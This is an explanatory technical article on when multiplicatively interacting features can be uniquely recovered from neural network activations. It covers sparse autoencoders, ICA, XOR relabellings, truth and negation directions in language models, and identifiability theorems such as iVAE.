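# When features that multiply can be uniquely recovered from a neural network's activations

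## Features, dictionaries and what it means to recover them uniquely

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called the activation, for every input or, in a language model, for every token (a word or piece of a word). We write x for this list and d for its length. Single entries of x, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are underlying quantities, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", that together generate x. Other fields call them sources, factors or latent variables. Researchers collect the r features in a vector z and assume that x = g(z) for some mixing map g.

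Researchers can see the activations but not z or g. They fit a dictionary, a list of directions in which they hope to find the features, to those activations. Two different sets of features may explain the same activations equally well, and this risk is greater when features multiply one another instead of adding up.

### Features as directions

The idea that a feature is a direction comes largely from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction wᵢ and the activation is the sum z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … . They expect networks to tend to represent features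 this way because most of a network's arithmetic is linear.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested addition directly. They gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activations resembled the third. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was stronger than a calibrated baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding raw pixels gave no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, though, and two objects side by side are about the easiest case for addition.

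Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so when the number of features r exceeds d, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up interference from others. Superposition works if features are sparse, with only a small number k active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example: two independent on-off features, each on with probability p, stored in one number as x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder that reads a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

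A neuron that responds to several features is not by itself evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45° away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions still don't overlap. The case against reading neurons directly is also weaker than it was in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a feature basis as learned dictionaries.

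### The sparse autoencoder

Most current dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an activation as a mostly zero code and then rebuilds it. In the common TopK form, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two steps are

ẑ = TopK(W(x − β)),  x̂ = Dẑ + β.

The columns of D are the atoms, and there are usually many more than d of them. The encoder subtracts an offset β from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which gives every atom a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the atoms, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts W, D and β to make the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

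The decoder only adds atoms together, so an active atom contributes the same direction whatever else is active. The training objective doesn't include z, so it rewards accurate reconstruction of x whether or not the atoms match the features that generated it. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that some decoder can read a feature's value from the claim that the feature's direction has been identified, and the first can be true without the second.

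### Interaction

Two features interact when the effect of one on the activation depends on the value of the other. The effect of zᵢ is the derivative ∂g/∂zᵢ, so interaction means that the cross derivative ∂²g/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is not zero everywhere. The standing example has two features and three fixed vectors a, b and c:

x = a z₁ + b z₂ + c z₁z₂.

Raising z₁ by one unit moves x by a + c z₂, and the cross derivative is c. On-off features have no derivatives, but the difference g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) takes the place of the cross derivative and also equals c. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with features for "star" and "coffee". When the two combine into the brand name Starbucks, the activation may need a direction, c, that neither feature supplies alone.

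With c = 0 the map is additive. More generally, *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) proves that a twice-differentiable map is a sum of separate functions, one per group of features, exactly when every cross derivative between groups is zero. Additivity is a weaker condition than linearity, since each function in the sum can be nonlinear. Terminology varies between papers. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) calls a zero cross derivative "at most 1st order interaction" and reserves "no interaction" for features that affect different coordinates of x.

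Correlation concerns how often values of the features occur together, whereas interaction concerns g. Independence also has a cross-derivative test, but it applies to the log density of the features. Features with a smooth positive density p(z) are independent when the cross derivatives of log p vanish. "Star" and "coffee" could occur together in most documents of some collection while x stays a z₁ + b z₂, and two independent features can have a large c. Correlation prevents interaction from being measured only in extreme cases, such as when two on-off features always switch on together. Then x takes only the values 0 and a + b + c, and no amount of data can separate c from a + b.

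Multiplication by a later layer also doesn't count as interaction at the earlier one. Suppose one layer stores two on-off features additively and the next computes "both are on", which is their product. The first layer's map still has c = 0, and the product term appears only in the next layer's activation. Shi and colleagues treat storing and computing as separate problems, but it is easy to confuse the two when testing a network. They review a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained one-layer networks make every pairwise AND of sparse on-off inputs approximately readable by a linear map. Finding an AND in an activation with a probe therefore doesn't establish that the network uses it.

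Even a real product term can be rewritten as part of a plain sum. If we treat z₃ = z₁z₂ as a separate feature with atom c, then x = a z₁ + b z₂ + c z₃. An atom for a product of features, like c, is a product atom. However, z₃ cannot vary freely, because z₁ and z₂ determine it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge more generally that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

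### Unique up to what?

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. If a model fails this condition, neither a better algorithm nor more data can make it identifiable. In the paper's example, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so even infinitely many tosses cannot determine μ and σ separately.

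The same failure can occur with features. For any invertible function h, the new features z′ = h(z) produce the same activations as z if the new mixing map undoes h before applying g. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that the data cannot rule out h if and only if the assumptions permit both the new map and the new distribution of features. The remaining ambiguity consists of every h that meets both conditions, and a further assumption about the map or the distribution can shrink it. The main cases run roughly in order from harmless ambiguity to ambiguity that prevents recovery of the features.

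| Remaining ambiguity | New features | What a reader of labels can still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | each z′ᵢ is some zⱼ times a non-zero constant | The label. An atom's number, units and sign are arbitrary |
| Shifts | z′ᵢ = zᵢ + sᵢ | Labels for changes in a feature. "Zero" need not mean "absent" |
| Invertible linear mixing | z′ = Mz | No single label. Linear readouts of a known concept still work |
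| Mixing within groups | any invertible map inside each group | A label for the group ("something about colour"), none for its members |
| Arbitrary invertible maps | z′ = h(z) | No label at all |

The sign and order of features usually cannot be recovered, and researchers accept this. For example, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ask whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left, but neither direction is more correct than the other.

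Shifts look equally innocent, and under an additive map they are, because the offset absorbs them. With a product term they are not. Put z₁ = z₁′ − s into the standing example and it becomes

x = −s a + a z₁′ + (b − s c) z₂ + c z₁′z₂.

The second feature's direction has changed from b to b − s c, although only the first feature changed. The direction of z₂ therefore depends on the choice of zero for z₁. Sparsity often determines that choice, since a feature that is off most of the time has a natural zero.

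The order of the next two rows is debatable. Linear mixing can spread every feature over every coordinate, but a regression on enough labelled examples undoes it. Mixing within a group stays inside that group but may be nonlinear, in which case no linear regression can undo it. Brady and colleagues aim for the group-level guarantee, which suits an object whose parts belong together. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in trained SAEs, where atoms that change from one training run to the next still concentrate in subspaces that recur. In the last row, any two scrambled functions that jointly carry the same information could replace labels such as "French" and "dog".

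### Linear ICA and the Gaussian rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) can undo linear mixing by making one assumption about the features. In the textbook example, several microphones in a room record several speakers, and the task is to recover each voice from the mixtures. The model is x = Az, where A is a square invertible matrix and the features z are statistically independent.

Suppose first that two features are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the features by any angle gives two new independent standard Gaussians. Adjusting the columns of A to compensate leaves every activation unchanged. For example, a 45° rotation gives the features (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and no test on the data can distinguish the original features from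 these two blends.

Now suppose both features are uniform between −1 and 1. The cloud of points is a square, and after a 45° turn it stands on one corner. When the first new coordinate is at its maximum, the second has to be zero, so the new coordinates depend on each other, and this dependence reveals the rotation.

Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general statement for smooth densities using the cross-derivative test for independence. Once the data are standardised to unit variance and zero correlation, two candidate sets of features can differ only by an orthogonal matrix U. Let qᵢ be the second derivative of the log density of feature i. If both candidate sets are independent, the matrix U diag(q₁, …, qᵣ) Uᵀ must be diagonal at every point. For Gaussian features, each qᵢ is −1 everywhere, so the product is −1 times the identity, which is diagonal for every U. For non-Gaussian features,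 qᵢ varies from point to point, so there is a point where all the qᵢ differ. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has unique eigenvectors up to order and sign, so U can only reorder the features and flip their signs.

One Gaussian feature doesn't prevent unique recovery, because the others can take values of qᵢ different from its constant −1. Two Gaussian features share that constant and can rotate into each other while the rest stay fixed, which is mixing within a group of two. The usual condition is therefore that the features are independent and at most one is Gaussian. An assumption about A can also rule out the rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a suitable sparsity pattern in the mixing does so even when the features are Gaussian.

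ICA has been only partly successful at aligning the representations of real networks. Nelson and colleagues measured how well ICA, applied without supervision, aligned the representations of pairs of separately trained models. For one pair of masked autoencoders (image models that fill in hidden patches), ICA achieved 59% of the error reduction possible with the best rotation fitted to both models. For two versions of the language model Pythia-160M, the figure was 25%.

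The square model does not cover superposition. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the only real differences between ICA and a probabilistic form of dictionary learning are that the dictionary has more components than dimensions and the data contain noise. The theorem also requires g to be linear, because independence alone does not identify the features when g can be any nonlinear function.

### The same answer and the right answer

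"Identifiable" has two senses in this literature. Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the optimum produces the same representation, up to a stated ambiguity, and structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the true underlying quantities. Only statistical identifiability can be measured on a real language model, because nobody has the true features to compare against.

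Nelson and colleagues make the first sense precise for SAEs. Two training runs on the same data give encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the atoms, with sign flips allowed, brings both D′ close to D and f′(x) close to f(x) for almost every activation x.

Stability of this kind is necessary for recovering the true features, but not sufficient. If two runs both found the true features up to order and sign, they would agree up to order and sign, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. But runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Principal component analysis, which returns perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives the same axes every time on data with distinct variances, and those axes are wrong if the true feature directions are not perpendicular. Similarly, a "Starbucks" atom that an SAE reliably learns may represent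 a feature of the network, or it may represent the product of two features, which the SAE's additive decoder cannot express in any other way.

Even if two solutions agree on the atoms, they may not agree on the codes. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another sum to zero, so a code with all three equally active reconstructs exactly the same activation as a code with none active. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be matched by another encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs.

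## A worked example: two on-off features with several exact descriptions

Suppose the two features in the running example x = a z₁ + b z₂ + c z₁z₂ are on-off and independent, and each is on with probability p. The activation then takes four values: 0 when both features are off, a when only z₁ is on, b when only z₂ is on, and a + b + c when both are on. At p = 0.1, these values have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Even unlimited data would determine only these four values and their probabilities, and several sets of features fit them exactly.

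### Three exact descriptions

The interacting description, which generated the data, has two features and a product term. An additive decoder can reproduce the same four points with three atoms. In the product description, the atoms are a, b and the product atom c, and all three are active when both features are on. In the exclusive description, the atoms are a, b and a + b + c, which stand for "z₁ alone", "z₂ alone" and "both", so at most one is active at a time.

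| Description | Active when only z₁ is on | Active when both are on | Expected active entries | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting | z₁ | z₁, z₂ | 2p | 0.20 |
| Product | a | a, b, c | 2p + p² | 0.21 |
| Exclusive | a | a + b + c | 2p − p² | 0.19 |

An SAE can compute either of the three-atom codes, because linearly independent atoms have exact linear readouts. A penalty on the number of active entries is lower for the exclusive atoms at every p. The average gap in active entries is 2p², because the codes differ only when both features are on, so at p = 0.01 it is only 0.0002. A TopK constraint distinguishes the codes more sharply, because the exclusive atoms reconstruct every activation exactly with k = 1, while the product description requires k = 3.

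The atom a also means something different in the two descriptions. In the product description, it is active whenever z₁ is on. In the exclusive description, it is inactive when z₂ is on too, which happens in a tenth of the cases where z₁ is on, so the label "z₁" is slightly wrong.

### Why sparsity penalties favour merged atoms

Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code, instead of a count. The atoms need a fixed length, usually one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the atoms and reducing the codes. With unit-length atoms, each code entry equals the length of the vector that its atom contributes. The two three-atom descriptions then have the same penalty when only one feature is on. When both are on, the penalty is ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ + ‖c‖ for the product description and ‖a + b + c‖ for the exclusive description. By the triangle inequality,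 the exclusive description's penalty is never larger, and the two penalties are equal only if all the non-zero vectors among a, b and c point the same way.

The same argument applies when the features don't interact. Take c = 0 and let a and b be perpendicular with length one. Two atoms are now enough, and they incur a penalty of 2 when both features are on. Adding a third atom in the direction of a + b would reduce this to √2, and the expected penalty at p = 0.1 would fall from 0.200 to 0.194. SAEs were designed for features that add like this, but an atom for the pair still improves the objective. Trained SAEs also merge features, and a merged atom is not by itself evidence that its features interact.

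The number of atoms limits merging. A set of r features has r(r − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 features and almost 50 million for 10,000. Product atoms for pairs are enough for any number of active features, provided no three features interact jointly. Fully exclusive atoms are worse, because each combination of features that occurs needs its own atom. Ten features need at most 55 atoms in the product description and up to 1,023 in the exclusive one.

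A dictionary of limited size can therefore merge only some pairs. Merging a pair reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to how often its features occur together, so frequent pairs are the most likely to get their own atom, whether or not they interact. A pair without its own atom is harder to interpret. Koromilas and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only the "star" and "coffee" atoms cannot tell whether a text is about Starbucks or just mentions both a star and coffee.

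If the dictionary has no spare atom for the interaction, leaving the interaction out does little harm to reconstruction. If the codes remain z₁ and z₂ and the decoder may use an offset, the best additive fit changes the atoms to a + pc and b + pc. Its average squared error is p²(1 − p)²‖c‖², or 0.0081‖c‖² at p = 0.1. Reconstruction error can therefore be low even when c is large, as long as the features rarely occur together.

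### Relabelling with XOR

Allowing a product term doesn't settle the matter either. Keep u₁ = z₁ and replace the other feature with u₂ = z₁ XOR z₂, which is on when exactly one of z₁ and z₂ is on. Since on-off values equal their own squares, the old quantities are

z₂ = u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂,  z₁z₂ = u₁ − u₁u₂.

Substituting these into x gives

x = (a + b + c) u₁ + b u₂ − (2b + c) u₁u₂.

This description also has two on-off features and a product term, and it gives the same activation in every state. For example, when only z₁ is on, both new features are on and the three terms add up to a.

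There are 4! = 24 ways to label four states with two on-off features. Swapping or negating the features gives eight versions of the same pair (two orders times four choices of negation), so there are 24/8 = 3 different pairs. Each consists of two of the features z₁, z₂ and z₁ XOR z₂. For the pair z₂ and z₁ XOR z₂, the product term's coefficient vector is −(2a + c).

Replacing z₁ with its negation, 1 − z₁, does no harm to the label, but it changes the direction of z₂ from b to b + c, just as shifting z₁ by a constant did.

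### What breaks the tie

Sparsity and independence both favour the original pair over u₁, u₂. At p = 0.1 the XOR is on with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.18, so u₁, u₂ has 0.28 active entries on average, against 0.20 for the original pair. The new features are also strongly dependent, since both are on with probability 0.09, whereas independence would require 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018.

A theorem about independence covers this case for every p. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) studies ICA in finite number systems, the smallest of which has only 0 and 1, with XOR as its addition. Independent bits can be recovered from an invertible XOR mixture, up to order, if and only if none of them is a fair coin. The proof uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Combining a bit with another independent, non-constant bit by XOR raises its entropy unless the bit is already fair,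 so the original bits are the least random ones available. All 24 relabellings of two bits are XOR mixtures, some with negations, so the theorem covers them all.

This condition is stricter than its counterpart in ordinary ICA, which still works when one feature is Gaussian. Here, a single fair bit can make recovery fail. If z₁ is fair and z₂ is on a tenth of the time, z₁ XOR z₂ is also fair and independent of z₂, so it could replace z₁ without being detected. When p = 0.5 for both features, all three pairs consist of independent fair bits with one active entry on average, so neither independence nor sparsity distinguishes them.

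Two features are also an unusually easy case. Take three independent features, each on with probability p, and exchange the labels of two states, "only z₁ on" and "only z₂ on". These states are equally likely, so the relabelled features are still independent and equally sparse, at any p. They are not just the original features renamed, because the other six states keep their labels. The exchange is not an XOR mixture, so Yeredor's theorem doesn't exclude it. An assumption about the mixing map could exclude it, because an additive map with distinct atoms is no longer additive after the relabelling.

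Additivity can also point away from the independent features. Suppose c = −2b. Then z₂ adds b to the activation when z₁ is off and subtracts b when z₁ is on, which is a clear interaction. In the XOR description, however, the product term vanishes and

x = (a − b) u₁ + b u₂.

The same activations can be described exactly by two features that interact or by two that add, so whether the features interact depends on the description as well as the network. At p = 0.1, the independence and additivity criteria conflict because the original pair is independent and the XOR pair is additive. An additive decoder with only two on-off codes would fit the data exactly using the XOR pair (or a negated version of it), but not using the features that generated the data.

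### Truth and negation in language models

Language models contain a close relative of this sign flip. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave LLaMA3-8B true and false statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", along with versions containing "not". They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 and approximated it as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τπ t_P.

Here μ is the average for the set of statements, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and π is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. With values of ±1, the product τπ carries the same information as an XOR. The direction t_G separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. On topics not used in the fit, t_P classified affirmative statements well and got nearly all negated ones wrong, as expected of an XOR direction. Two principal components accounted for over 60% of the truth-related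 variance and lay close to these two directions.

To apply the formula to the example, let the on-off features z₁ and z₂ mean "negated" and "true". Then b = 2(t_G + t_P) and c = −4t_P, so the XOR description has the product vector −(2b + c) = −4t_G. The features "negated" and "true" are additive if t_P is zero, and "negated" and the XOR are additive if t_G is zero. If neither is zero, both descriptions need a product term.

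The XOR is on for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and off for both versions with Australia, so it records whether the city and the country match. We could equally treat "match" as the basic feature and define truth as a combination of match and negation. The researchers balanced true with false statements and affirmative with negated ones, a balance that ordinary text would not have. As a result, each of the three features is on half the time and any two are independent, so independence and sparsity can't be used to choose between these descriptions.

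Which of the descriptions is closer to additive depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the measurement at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is transitional, and they read the early direction as a sign that probes pick up sentence polarity before the model has computed truth. "Match" is a more specific reading of the same direction, and it would make sense for a model to look up whether Paris is in France before applying the "not".

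The formula also predicts when a truth probe will fail. Going from false to true moves an affirmative statement by 2(t_G + t_P) and a negated one by 2(t_G − t_P). The inner product of these movements is 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²), so a probe that points along the affirmative movement should rank negated statements backwards when t_P is longer, fail to separate them when the lengths are equal, and rank them correctly when t_G is longer. Published results roughly match these predictions. In layers 4 to 10, the affirmative-trained probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones, and by the middle layers they generalised well. At layer 12 of the slightly older model, Bürger and colleagues found that negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction.

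### XORs with no apparent use

A model has reason to combine truth with negation. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested two features that a model has no obvious reason to combine: whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and whether it contains "not". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B predicted their XOR almost perfectly.

Without any interaction, a linear probe for XOR can still reach 75% accuracy when the four states are equally common, because a probe that computes OR agrees with XOR in three of them. If c = 0, no linear probe can do better, because the segment from a to b crosses the segment from 0 to a + b at their shared midpoint, so no flat boundary can put the two segments on opposite sides. Near-perfect accuracy therefore means that c is not zero, though a small c is enough if there is little noise in its direction. When Marks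 shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, which suggests that the interaction came from training.

The effect is not universal. One commenter on the post combined the Alice prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

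A third commenter proposed that the XORs are a side effect of how the model computes the individual features. It may compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is on, for instance because the two compete for the same attention heads. In the example's notation, the effect of z₁ changes from a to a + c when z₂ comes on, and any consistent difference like this can make the XOR readable.

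This also helps explain a puzzle that Marks raised. If z₂ is off throughout the training data, z₁ and the XOR are identical there, so a probe for z₁ might learn the XOR instead and fail once z₂ comes on, yet many probes generalise. When z₂ is on, a probe along a still ranks examples with z₁ on above those with z₁ off as long as a·(a + c) is positive. A small c satisfies that condition while leaving the XOR readable. Marks's data fit this account, since the two original features appeared in the first and third principal components and their XOR only from about the sixth onwards.

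*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a related explanation based on the size of a probe's weights. Newgas trained a small network with 100 on-off inputs, three of them on at a time, to output the AND of every pair from 1,000 hidden neurons. In the learned solution, every neuron contributes to every output. A linear readout of the same neurons can also produce XORs, but it needs larger weights. In a worked case, the XOR readout's largest total weight on any group of neurons is 40/3, compared with 4 for reading a single input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so in most settings it will favour the single input when both fit the data.

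## Why independence is not enough, and what extra information repairs it

Two on-off features have only 24 relabellings, and independence identifies the original pair as long as neither feature is on exactly half the time. Continuous features have infinitely many relabellings. If g can be any smooth invertible map, infinitely many of these relabellings keep the features independent, so even unlimited data cannot identify the true features. The known repairs either use extra information that changes the features' distribution or assume that each activation coordinate depends on only a few features. Most of them let features interact freely but require other conditions that language-model activations may not meet.

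### Independent features exist for any data

As Hyvärinen and colleagues recount, Darmois published the basic construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Take an activation with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and let F be a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of the data at or below a value. Then define

u₁ = F(x₁),  u₂ = F(x₂ | x₁).

Here u₁ is the percentile of x₁ among all activations, and u₂ is the percentile of x₂ among activations with the same x₁. The percentiles of a continuous variable are uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for u₂ at every value of x₁, so u₂ is independent of x₁ and therefore of u₁. We can also recover the activations from u₁ and u₂, because u₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and u₂ together determine x₂. These two independent features therefore reproduce the data exactly, whatever the data are.

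With more coordinates, each one in turn becomes its percentile given the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes this as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt, the procedure that makes a list of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that this method produces independent components even if the true features depend on one another. Finding independent components in a network's activations is therefore no evidence that the network has independent features.

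The running example shows how far the result can be from the truth. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let a = (1, 0) and b = c = (0, 1). Then

x₁ = z₁,  x₂ = z₂ + z₁z₂ = (1 + z₁) z₂.

Starting from x₁ gives the right answer. In that case u₁ equals z₁, and for a fixed x₁ the second coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1 + x₁, so u₂ = x₂/(1 + x₁) = z₂. Starting from x₂ gives a different pair, v₁ = F(x₂) and v₂ = F(x₁ | x₂). When x₂ is at most 1, which happens 69% of the time, these are

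v₁ = (ln 2)(1 + z₁) z₂,  v₂ = log₂(1 + z₁).

This pair is also independent and uniform, but v₁ depends on both z₁ and z₂. With z₂ fixed at 0.4, raising z₁ from 0 to 1 doubles v₁ from 0.28 to 0.55. The true features interact everywhere, but the new features don't interact in 69% of the data. There, x₁ = 2^v₂ − 1 and x₂ = v₁/ln 2, so each coordinate depends on a single new feature.

We could get many more such pairs by first replacing x₁ with another function of both coordinates. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, if independence is the only requirement, any observed variable could count as an independent component. By the same criterion, every neuron in a neural network would count as a feature.

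### Knowing each feature's distribution does not help

Linear ICA detects a rotation from the shape of the features' distribution, but a nonlinear map can hide the rotation by first changing that shape. Gresele and colleagues write the trick as

z′ = F⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F(z)))),

where F now stands for the features' own cumulative distributions, Φ is that of a standard Gaussian, and R is any rotation. Reading from the inside out, F turns each feature into a percentile and Φ⁻¹ turns the percentiles into Gaussian values. R rotates these, which leaves their distribution unchanged, and the last two steps restore the original distribution. With uniform features and a 45° rotation, for example, the point (0.5, 0.9) moves to about (0.18, 0.82). The new features have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on both. Restricting g can exclude such maps, and Gresele and colleagues take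 that route.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent features with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new feature depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that uses only x therefore cannot distinguish the new features from the old ones.

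They then tested whether practical methods avoid the problem anyway. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a random code and decodes it again. The variants added a pressure towards independent code entries. They trained more than 12,000 models, running each method at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on seven sets of simple images whose true factors, such as shape and position, were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well models separated the true factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

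It was also hard to pick out the good models. Reconstruction error and other scores computed without labels showed no clear relation to success. The team also took settings that had scored well in one case and compared the models they produced with randomly chosen ones. On the same images and the same measure, the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure was different too.

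Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that recovery is impossible in practice. Real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. An SAE assumes sparse codes and an additive decoder, which these VAEs did not, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the theorem implies that any uniqueness an SAE has must come from those assumptions, which must also be true of the network.

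### Features whose distribution changes with context

The percentile construction works on one distribution of activations at a time. Suppose each activation comes with an observed auxiliary variable s, such as a time period or document type, that changes the distribution of the features but not g. A candidate set of features must then be independent for every value of s, and the percentile features usually do not meet this requirement.

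The running example can be extended with a second type of document in which z₁ has density 2z₁, so high values are more common, while z₂ stays uniform. The true features are still independent. The density at each point is now 2z₁ times its density in the first type. When x₂ is at most 1, z₁ depends only on v₂, but when x₂ is above 1, it also depends on v₁. The factor 2z₁ therefore doesn't split into a function of v₁ times a function of v₂, and the false pair is no longer independent. One extra document type is enough to rule out this pair, but ruling out every false set takes many more.

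*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turned this idea into a method. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. Linear ICA on the network's learned representation then recovers each source up to a function of that source alone. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) instead uses each source's dependence on its own past. The sources must then be independent of one another at every time lag, which again gives many more constraints. If the sources are Gaussian, this method undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

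Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general result for a model they call the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It assumes that x = g(z) plus independent noise, that g never sends two sets of features to the same point, and that there are no more features than dimensions. Given s, the features are independent with density

p(z | s) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(s)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(s)).

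Each feature has m fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, and the auxiliary variable s changes only their weights λᵢⱼ. The factor Qᵢ doesn't depend on s, and Zᵢ makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian feature whose mean and variance both change with s, m is 2 and the functions are z and z². The theorem requires rm + 1 values of s, and the changes in the weights from one of these values to the other rm must be linearly independent. With r Gaussian features of this kind, that means 2r + 1 values of s.

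Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof for m = 1. Without noise, the log density of an activation in context s is

log p(x | s) = Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(s) Tᵢ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(s)] + V(x),

where V(x) accounts for how the inverse of g stretches space. Now subtract the same expression for a reference context s₀. Both Qᵢ and V cancel, because neither depends on the context, and what remains is a weighted sum of the Tᵢ(zᵢ) plus a constant. Any rival description of the data must give the same value. Repeating this for r further contexts gives r linear equations, and solving them shows that the rival functions T′ᵢ(z′ᵢ) are a linear mixture of the true ones, plus constants. No restriction on interactions was necessary, because everything nonlinear about g sits in V.

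A linear mixture of the Tᵢ remains. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, this mixture reduces to a reordering if m is at least 2, or if m is 1 and each Tᵢ is non-monotonic, as z² is. Each recovered feature then depends on only one true feature, though sometimes part of that feature is lost. For instance, when only the variances change, the simplest models recover the square of each feature but not its sign.

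Mixing remains if the features are Gaussian and only their means change. This exception matters for interaction. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have equal variances, and put z₁′ = z₁ + z₂ and z₂′ = z₁ − z₂. The new features are independent Gaussians in every context, and

z₁z₂ = (z₁′² − z₂′²)/4.

The product is now a difference of two functions, each of one new feature, so the running example is additive in the new features. No amount of data from such contexts could settle whether the features interact. By contrast, replacing each feature with a smooth invertible function of itself preserves interactions because, by the chain rule, this only multiplies the cross derivative by non-zero factors.

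The simulations by Khemakhem and colleagues met the theorem's conditions. Five features changed distribution across 40 segments of 1,000 points each, and a small neural network mixed them. The recovered features had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed. In a separate test, one observed coordinate was enough to identify the segment. The older segment-classification method failed there because its network could classify segments without separating the features. The same failure could occur with document types if one direction in the activations is enough to distinguish them.

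Even when the theorem applies, a trained model may not reach the solution it describes. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), iVAE in practice needs an infinitely flexible generative model, a matching family of approximate posteriors, infinite data and the global optimum of the training objective. The paper also replaces the observed auxiliary variable with one learned from the data.

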